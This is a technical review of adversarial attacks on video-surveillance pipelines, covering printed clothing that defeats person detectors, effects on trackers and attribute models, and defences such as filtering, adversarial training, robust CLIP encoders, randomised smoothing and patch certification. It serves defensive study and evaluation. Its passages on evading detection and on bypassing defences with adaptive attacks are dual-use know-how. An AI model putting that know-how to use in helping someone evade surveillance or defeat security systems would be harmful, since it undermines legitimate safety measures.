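In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) attacked the detector, the first stage of the system. They printed patterns on clothing and filmed people with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. The table shows how often YOLO-v5n, a small detector that the pattern was designed to defeat, found the person in ten videos. AdvTexture is an older pattern that also covers the clothing.

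| Clothing | Standing | Running | Swinging arms | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8.4% | 48.9% | 61.3% | 53.3% |
| AdvSerial | 8.7% | 15.8% | 29.3% | 35.6% |

The two patterns work equally well on a person standing still. Movement weakens both, though it weakens AdvTexture much more. Huang and colleagues explain that moving limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose uncovered parts of the body. The patterns made for two older detectors, YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3, almost never worked from some angles behind the person.

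This attack worked better at a distance, unlike the one on re-identification. The detectors' confidence scores fell as people walked from 5 to 30 metres away. A distant person occupies few pixels and is already harder to detect, so the pattern does not have to lower the score as far.

Huang and colleagues included a control that the attribute trial lacks. In computer-rendered scenes, YOLO-v2 missed 13% to 17% of people with plain white, plain grey or random patterns, compared with 90% with AdvSerial. In simulated fog and at night, a detector missed 26% to 31% of people in ordinary clothes, so some of the failures in those conditions would have happened without the attack.

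The evidence on whether adversarial patterns transfer to other detectors is inconsistent. In one test, a pattern designed against YOLO-v2 made Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, miss 79% of people. In another, patterns from YOLO models made Faster R-CNN miss at most 30%. The more recent YOLO-v12n still found 92% of people wearing the pattern.

Neither trial measured attributes. A detector detects whether a person is present and where. If it misses someone, the attribute model receives no crop, and the system has no description of that person. A re-identification model compares two images, and its features can change enough to prevent a match while every attribute prediction stays correct. Measuring attribute errors would require running an attribute model on the footage and relabelling the people as they appear wearing the pattern, because a printed shirt may correctly gain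 a label such as "logo".

### From the camera to the search result

A system that searches video by description typically detects people in each frame, crops and resizes their images, links the crops of each person into a track, predicts attributes, combines the predictions from several frames and stores the result for searching. These steps can weaken an attack or let it through.

| Step | What could weaken an attack | What could let it persist |
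|---|---|---|
| Detection | A shifted or larger box moves and rescales the pattern | A missed person never reaches the later steps |
| Cropping and resizing | Fine detail averages out | The attacker adds noise after this step |
| Tracking | The tracker bridges gaps using motion or appearance | The tracker depends on the detector that the attack defeats |
| Attribute recognition | The model differs from the one the attacker used | Both models share a public encoder |
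| Combining frames | Errors in different frames cancel out | A worn pattern causes the same error in every frame |
| Search | Partial matches stay in the results | A strict filter removes anyone with one wrong label |

Yan and Hu (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, describe a similar problem in pedestrian detection. They argue that earlier physical attacks disrupted only part of the multi-stage decision process, so the remaining stages could offset the patch. Their attack targets several stages together.

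Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on tracking. Under attack, the failure rate of ByteTrack, which links the boxes that a detector finds, rose from 8% to 89%, and its longest run of lost frames rose from 8 to 47. For DeepSort, which also depends on a detector, the longest run rose from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds of video at 25 frames a second. QDTrack makes more use of appearance over time. Its failure rate rose from 15% to 29%, but its longest run of lost frames did not change. The failure rate rose only from 5% to 6% for SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching an image template and needs no detector after the start.

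A broken track could cause attribute errors even if the attribute model works perfectly. Under attack, ByteTrack's average number of track breaks rose from 3.7 to 9.7, and its average number of identity switches rose from 1.0 to 2.1. A break can split one person into several short records, each based on fewer frames. An identity switch can put one person's backpack and another's coat in the same record. Huang and colleagues did not test whether either problem affected attribute results.

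Combining frames helps only if the errors differ from frame to frame. If a system takes a majority vote over 15 frames and an attack has an independent 30% chance of flipping the label in each, the vote will be wrong only 5% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the vote will be wrong 79% of the time, so combining frames makes the result worse. Errors in real video are unlikely to be independent, because the person wears the same pattern throughout and neighbouring frames look alike. If the attack succeeds in either all the frames of a track or none, voting has no effect.

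Other rules for combining frames favour different attacks, and a rule that makes it harder to hide an object can make it easier to add a false one. Suppose a system reports a backpack if it detects one in any of 20 frames, and an attack's success in each frame is independent of the others. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the backpack in each frame will hide it from the whole track only 12% of the time, but an attack with a 5% chance of adding a false backpack in each frame will succeed 64% of the time.

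A search system that ranks people by the number of matching labels tolerates labeling errors better than a strict filter. In a search for "man, hat, backpack", it could still show a man whose hat the model missed above people who match only one label. If labels are stored, an error made on the day of recording stays in the database until someone processes the footage again. Reprocessing it with a different attribute model might help, since Kong and colleagues' noise hardly affected VTB or MambaPAR, but only if the operator has kept the video or the crops.

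All three physical trials tested research models. Huang and colleagues used a commercial Hikvision camera, but they ran publicly available detectors on its footage. The trials therefore give no failure rate for any company's attribute search product.

### The EU's robustness requirement

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum score. The high-risk list includes biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes, and under an amendment adopted in 2026, the requirements apply to listed systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already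 in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many attribute recognition systems may fall outside this category. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude assigning an age or gender to a customer from biometric data, and labels for coats and backpacks do not describe the body. Developers of systems that do qualify still lack an official technical standard for robustness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems covers quality management.

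## Tests of defences

Only one published experiment, in the ASL-PAR study, seems to have tested a defence on surveillance attributes. Kong and colleagues added two components to PromptPAR and measured how much accuracy these restored on images containing the universal noise.

### A filter and learnable prompts

One component is a single convolutional layer that filters the image before it reaches the image encoder, without changing the image's size. Training adjusts this filter to bring noisy images as close as possible to the originals. The other component is a learnable text prompt that shifts the features of the attribute sentences so that they match the image features again. The table gives the results on PETA.

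| Images | Component marked in the published results | mA | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 88.76 | 89.04 | 89.74 | 89.18 |
| With universal noise | None | 48.25 | 46.72 | 41.54 | 43.29 |
| With universal noise | Filter | 85.54 | 85.02 | 87.18 | 85.78 |
| With universal noise | Prompt | 85.82 | 85.27 | 87.55 | 86.11 |

The filter restores 92% of the lost mA. For the last row, the published table marks only the prompt, but Kong and colleagues say the prompt offsets the noise that the filter leaves behind, which implies that the row includes both. If so, the prompt adds only 0.28 points of mA. If the table is right, the prompt alone does slightly better than the filter alone, and the paper has no result for the two together.

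These scores are weak evidence of how the model would cope with new attacks, because the noise is one fixed image, the defence needs noisy images for training, and the preprint reports no test with a different pattern. A defender who has the noise could subtract it from every input. This would recover the original image, except where adding the noise had pushed a colour value past black or white. Subtraction should bring mA close to 88.76% without any training, about three points higher than the filter does.

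The filter can blend neighbouring pixels and colours in a way that weakens the noise but also loses some real detail. It cannot subtract the exact pattern, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere and the pattern varies across the image. The filter might therefore also weaken other noise with a similar texture, but Kong and colleagues did not test this.

Universal noise is also easy to correct at the model's output. In a linear model, it has the same effect as moving each attribute's threshold, so moving the thresholds back undoes the attack completely. The prompt may do something similar, since it changes the sentence features in the same way for every image. No single shift can correct noise computed separately for each image.

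An adaptive attacker would compute new noise with the filter and prompt in place. Gradients pass through both as through any other layer, so this should take about as much work as the original attack. Kong and colleagues did not report such an attack or run their six per-image attacks against the defended model. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* notes that an attacker may want to turn any subset of labels on or off. With 35 attributes there are $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, possible label combinations, so one known noise pattern covers very few of the attacks a defence could face.

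The preprint also gives no scores for the defended model on unaltered images. Most images in a working system are unaltered, so a filter that blurred them slightly could cause more errors over a year than an occasional attack. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is hard to deploy because it needs a large amount of noisy training data.

Song and colleagues recommend JPEG compression as a practical defence because it needs no training. However, they tested it on attacks that were not designed to withstand compression.

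### Adversarial training with many labels

Adversarial training uses fresh attacks throughout training instead of one finished pattern. At each step, an attack such as PGD perturbs the training images to fool the current model, and the model then learns to label the perturbed images correctly. For weights $\theta$ and $M$ attributes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{M}L_j(x+\delta,y_j;\theta)\Big].$$

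*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful empirical defence up to that time. Empirical defences resist the attacks researchers have tried but have no proof of robustness, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

For a model that chooses one class per image, the obvious attack to use in training is one that causes any wrong prediction. The developer of an attribute model has to decide which labels to attack, and the sum in the formula is only one option. In a linear model with 35 attributes whose gradients are orthogonal and have length 1, an attack of L2 length $\epsilon$ that pushes equally on every label lowers each margin by $\epsilon/\sqrt{35}$, or $0.17\epsilon$. An attack of the same length on "backpack" alone lowers that margin by $\epsilon$. Training only against the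 joint attack therefore never exposes the model to changes in the backpack score as large as a single-label attack can cause. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.3, the joint attack lowers each margin by $0.57\epsilon$, so the gap is smaller but still considerable.

Attacking every attribute separately would close the gap but take much more computation. Ten steps of PGD need ten gradient computations per image, so 35 separate attacks need 350. Picking one attribute at random for each image keeps the number at ten but neglects rare cases. If 2% of people wear hats, only one attack in 1,750 would try to hide a real hat, and the other attacks on that attribute would try to add a false one. Developers could choose hat wearers more often, much as they already give rare attributes more weight in the loss.

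Researchers could also train models against selective attacks, which change some labels and leave the rest unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that these two goals often require opposing changes to the image, which makes selective attacks harder to compute. This difficulty matters because training on weak attacks does little to make a model robust.

Object detectors raise a similar problem because their loss covers both an object's class and its location. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) compares detectors trained against attacks on the classification loss, the location loss, individual objects and whole classes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for person attributes, or any test of adversarial training on a surveillance attribute model. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD training in a classifier that can assign several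 verbs to one image, but its purpose is to smooth the boundaries between verbs.

The benefits may also be uneven. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images and widens the differences in error between classes. If the same happens with attributes, accuracy could fall most for the rare and vague ones that models already recognise poorly.

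### Robust CLIP encoders

PromptPAR keeps its CLIP encoders frozen, so a developer could replace the image encoder with one that others have already trained to resist attacks. Only PromptPAR's small trained parts would then need retraining. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), a method called TeCoA was the first to make a vision-language model more robust on labels it had not been fine-tuned for. TeCoA trains the image encoder to keep an attacked image close to the text for its correct class. FARE, a later method, keeps the attacked image's features close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered image.

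*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison because it includes images with several labels each. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP in different ways on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures with one label each, using attacks with an L-infinity bound of 1/255. They then tested the encoders on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each image, they used a 100-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack to disturb several labels at once, and took each model's three highest-scoring objects as its answers. The table gives the F1 of those three answers. UCAT is Lu and colleagues' own method.

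| Encoder | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 45.9 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| TeCoA | 34.1 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| FARE | 44.4 | 33.9 | 22.7 | 13.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 32.7 | 23.7 | 13.6 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.7 | 33.4 | 28.0 | 18.9 |
| UCAT | 42.1 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 21.6 |

Fine-tuning helps a great deal. At a bound of 4/255, the original CLIP is nearly useless, while UCAT keeps about half of its score and loses only 3.8 points on unaltered images. But the surveillance experiments used a bound of 10/255, 2.5 times the largest tested here, and every encoder in the table is already losing accuracy quickly by 4/255.

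UCAT's design suits images with several labels better than TeCoA's. TeCoA pulls an attacked image towards one correct text and treats every other label as wrong, even if the photograph also shows those objects. UCAT adds a penalty that preserves the image's similarities to all the labels. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for label $k$, the method computes

$$\alpha_k=\exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\Big)$$

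and uses these values as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that sum to 1. The penalty is the divergence between the distributions for the attacked and the unaltered image. It keeps both the relative order of the labels and the overall strength of the evidence. A developer would have to adapt it for person attributes, whose separate sigmoids produce probabilities that need not sum to 1.

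Lu and colleagues also found that the original CLIP often has higher confidence scores on attacked images than on unaltered ones. If the same is true of attribute models, an operator who reviews only low-confidence labels would miss many attacks.

Their tests on 16 datasets with one label per image show that the choice of attack can greatly change measured accuracy. With a bound of 1/255, PMG-AFT's average accuracy was 31.6% under PGD and UCAT's was 32.2%. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, PMG-AFT fell to 17.9% and UCAT only to 30.6%. FARE fell from 12.8% to 2.3%. A test with PGD alone would have made PMG-AFT and UCAT look similarly robust. UCAT's clean accuracy on these datasets was 54.2%, ten percentage points below the original CLIP's.

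*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) changes the training data instead, fine-tuning CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, which resemble the data CLIP first learned from. After fine-tuning on 100,000 such pairs, one CLIP model averaged 56.1% accuracy over 14 datasets without an attack and 33.6% under AutoAttack, again at 1/255. Captions often mention what people wear and carry, so this method might suit person attributes better than training on images with a single object label.

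A developer could also start from a robust image classifier that has no text encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes training a linear map from such a classifier's features to those of CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder in PromptPAR. The mapped features can then be compared with CLIP's text features. Classifiers trained on large amounts of attacked data gave the strongest results on labels they had not been trained to recognise.

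Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these encoders in a person attribute model. Such a test would need new noise computed through the encoder being tested. Kong and colleagues' existing noise barely affected VTB, which has no special protection but uses a different image encoder from the one used to compute the noise. A robust encoder could therefore withstand the existing noise merely because it is different too.

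### A penalty on attacks that spread between labels

The risk bound that Yang and colleagues derived suggests that a model is more vulnerable when one perturbation can damage several labels at once. Their defence, ARM-SAE, discourages this during training. Let $t_j$ be $+1$ if the person has attribute $j$ and $-1$ otherwise. For each training image, the method adds a multiple of the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

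$$\phi(x)=\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^M}\left\|\sum_{j=1}^{M}b_j\,\frac{t_j\nabla_x z_j(x)}{\max\big(e^{t_jz_j(x)},\,a\big)}\right\|_2.$$

The maximum selects the group of labels that a single perturbation could damage most. The penalty is large when the gradients of these labels are long and point in similar directions. The denominator gives more weight to labels near their thresholds. A label on its threshold has a weight of 1, while a correct label with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.14. The constant $a$ stops badly wrong labels from dominating. Checking all $2^M$ groups would take too long, so the method builds a group greedily, adding one label at a time.

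Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on Creepware, VOC 2012 and Planet, an environmental image dataset with 17 labels. The table gives micro-F1 under attack. "Separate penalties" is a version that penalises each label's gradient individually and ignores whether the gradients point the same way.

| Dataset | Attack budget | No penalty | Separate penalties | ARM-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
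| Creepware | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VOC 2012 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Planet | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Planet | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

ARM-SAE did better than separate penalties every time, which suggests that limiting the spread between labels helps beyond shrinking the gradients. It improved the score on VOC 2012, but the model still fell far below its clean score of 0.83, especially at the larger budget.

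The loss of clean accuracy is known only for Creepware. Micro-F1 fell by six points, but macro-F1 fell by 20, from 0.66 to 0.46. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so the larger drop probably means that performance fell most on rare labels. This would be a serious drawback for surveillance, where hats and backpacks are much rarer than trousers. A model often recognises a rare attribute partly from the common ones that accompany it, and the penalty weakens those connections.

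The penalty could also help attacks that target attribute combinations contrary to the learned correlations, as ASL-PAR and many selective attacks do. In the earlier two-attribute example, making the gradients orthogonal without changing the margins would reduce the perturbation required for such an attack from $3.16m$ to $1.41m$.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value.

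Suppose that the model answers "backpack" on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share answering "backpack" is then at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a linear model whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift. The vote stays the same as long as this share exceeds one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

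$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it applies to PromptPAR as well as to a convolutional network. No larger radius can be proved from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone. An attribute model could use one set of noisy copies for all its labels and obtain a separate radius for each. An operator would then know how secure the "backpack" label is, even if an attack changes other labels.

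The guarantee covers only small perturbations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the L2 radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only about three quarters of one colour step. The 10/255 bound in the surveillance experiments allows an L2 length of up to 15.2, about 13 times the guaranteed radius.

Stronger noise does not solve this. To reach a radius of 15.2 with $p=0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 6.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the image unrecognisable. With $\sigma$ kept at 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ would have to be about 30, and no realistic number of samples could establish a $p$ that high.

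Sampling also limits the radius. If a system uses 1,000 noisy copies of each crop and must have 99.9% confidence in the results for 35 attributes together, it can certify a $p$ of at most about 0.9896, even when all 1,000 copies agree. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius then cannot exceed about 1.16. Processing 100,000 crops a day with this many copies already takes 100 million runs of the model per day.

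Low resolution reduces the guarantee further when the attacker alters the crop before the system enlarges it. Enlarging PETA's smallest crop to a height of 224 pixels turns each recorded pixel into a block of about 33. Enlargement copies a change to one recorded value across the block, so the change's L2 length grows 5.7 times. A radius of 1.16 in the enlarged image therefore protects only against changes of length up to about 0.20 in the recorded crop. Changing every recorded value by 10/255 produces a change of length 1.75, nearly nine times that limit.

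On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Larger radii needed stronger noise, which lowered the smoothed models' ordinary accuracy from 67% at 0.5 to 57% at 1 and 44% at 3.

When a perturbation is larger than the certified radius, the proof no longer applies, but a smoothed model may still resist many such perturbations in practice. Nobody seems to have measured this for person attribute recognition.

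### MultiGuard and the number of true labels

A separate radius for each label does not account for the attacker having to use one perturbation against all the labels. The attacker may be able to remove either of two labels but not both. MultiGuard, which Jia and colleagues introduced as the first provable defence for multi-label models, makes use of this constraint.

The underlying model predicts the $k'$ most likely labels for each noisy copy, and MultiGuard outputs the $k$ labels that appear most often across the copies. It also guarantees that at least $e$ of the true labels will be among the $k$ it outputs under any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $R$.

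The simpler part of the proof compares worst cases. The attack can lower a true label's probability from $p$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, and raise a false label's from $q$ to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+R/\sigma)$. Suppose a person has a hat and a backpack, with $k'=2$, $k=3$ and $R=\sigma=0.5$.

| Label | True? | Probability without attack | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
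| Hat | Yes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Backpack | Yes | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Handbag | No | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Skirt | No | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Scarf | No | 0.05 | 0.26 |

At 0.74, "hat" still ranks above every false label, so it stays in the output. "Backpack" can fall below all three false labels, so MultiGuard guarantees only one of the two true labels.

The full theorem also considers groups of labels jointly. The probabilities of all the labels must add up to $k'$, which limits how far an attack can lower the probabilities of several true labels or raise those of several false ones at once. On VOC 2007, considering labels jointly raised the guaranteed recall at a radius of 0.5 from 48.8% to 66.4%.

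Jia and colleagues trained the underlying models on noisy images, then tested 500 images from each of three photo datasets, VOC 2007, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. The results below are for VOC 2007 with $\sigma=0.5$, $k'=1$, $k=3$ and a radius of 0.5. The older method extends a guarantee designed for classifiers that choose one class per image.

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
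|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 24.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| MultiGuard | 31.3 | 66.4 | 42.6 |

These are lower limits that hold for every attack within the radius. The precision is low partly because MultiGuard always outputs three labels, even for a photograph of a single object. On average, it guarantees 0.94 true labels per image.

That fixed number of labels suits surveillance poorly, because one person may have five of the listed attributes and another ten. The guarantee also covers only how many true labels the system keeps. A system that keeps eight of a person's nine attributes may still miss the backpack, and it may also report a hat that isn't there. For searches by a single attribute, a separate radius for each label is more useful, though more conservative.

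### Guarantees against patches

L2 guarantees give little protection against a strong patch. The 30 by 30 patch that Kong and colleagues tested contains 2,700 colour values, and changing each by half the full range gives an L2 length of 26. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) instead provides a guarantee against an attacker who can change the pixels inside a patch of limited size in any way but cannot change the rest of the image.

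PatchDEMUX treats each label as a separate yes/no question and applies an existing defence, PatchCleanser, to each. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. It then compares the model's predictions under each mask.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | PatchDEMUX, no attack | PatchDEMUX, guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
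| MS-COCO | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9 |
| VOC 2007 | 96.1 | 92.6 | 56.0 |

The scores are average precision, which summarises precision at different levels of recall. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but the defence lowers the scores by four to six points when there is no attack.

Jacob and colleagues mention video surveillance as a use for multi-label classifiers but do not test person attributes. Small items such as hats and handbags could be hard to protect with masking, because a mask large enough to hide a patch may also hide the item. The classifier would then give conflicting answers across the masked images, and the system could not certify the label. Gender and long trousers show over a larger area and should be easier to protect. The defence also assumes a limited patch size, which excludes adversarial clothing that covers most of the body.

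### What an adequate test would include

A test of any of these defences on surveillance images should first measure recognition accuracy on unaltered images with the defence switched on. No one in the training set should appear in the test set. PETA's usual split puts some of the same people in both, which makes recognition look much easier than it is. For consistency checks and other defences that reject images, the test should also report the false alarm rate.

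The attacks should compute new noise for each image through every part of the defence, including filters, prompts and any random steps. At least one attack should target all labels together, another single labels and a third plausible combinations of labels, because a model trained against one of these attacks may be weak against the others. Researchers should increase the number of steps until the damage levels off and repeat each attack from several random starting points. Kong and colleagues' universal noise could remain one of the tests, with plain subtraction as a baseline.

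A defence can make gradient-based attacks fail by making the gradients uninformative, even though the labels remain easy to flip. An attack that needs no gradients helps to reveal this. *MLA-CoE* (2026) describes one that uses only the model's output labels. It searches for a perturbation that hides a single label, using an evolutionary algorithm that splits the search into parts. The experiments covered two multi-label models and two datasets. Removing the limit on the perturbation, as in the face experiments, can also expose a failed search.

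Tests need several perturbation bounds because defences that perform similarly at 1/255 can perform very differently at 4/255. Bounds of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would allow comparison with the robust CLIP encoders, and a bound of 10/255 would allow comparison with ASL-PAR. Tests of smoothing also need L2 bounds, and tests of a patch defence need several patch sizes.

Finally, the results should list each attribute separately, with one rate for hiding it and another for adding it falsely. An average over 35 attributes can conceal a large drop in one of them. If a defence lowered mA for hats from 86% to 50%, the overall mA would fall by about one point.
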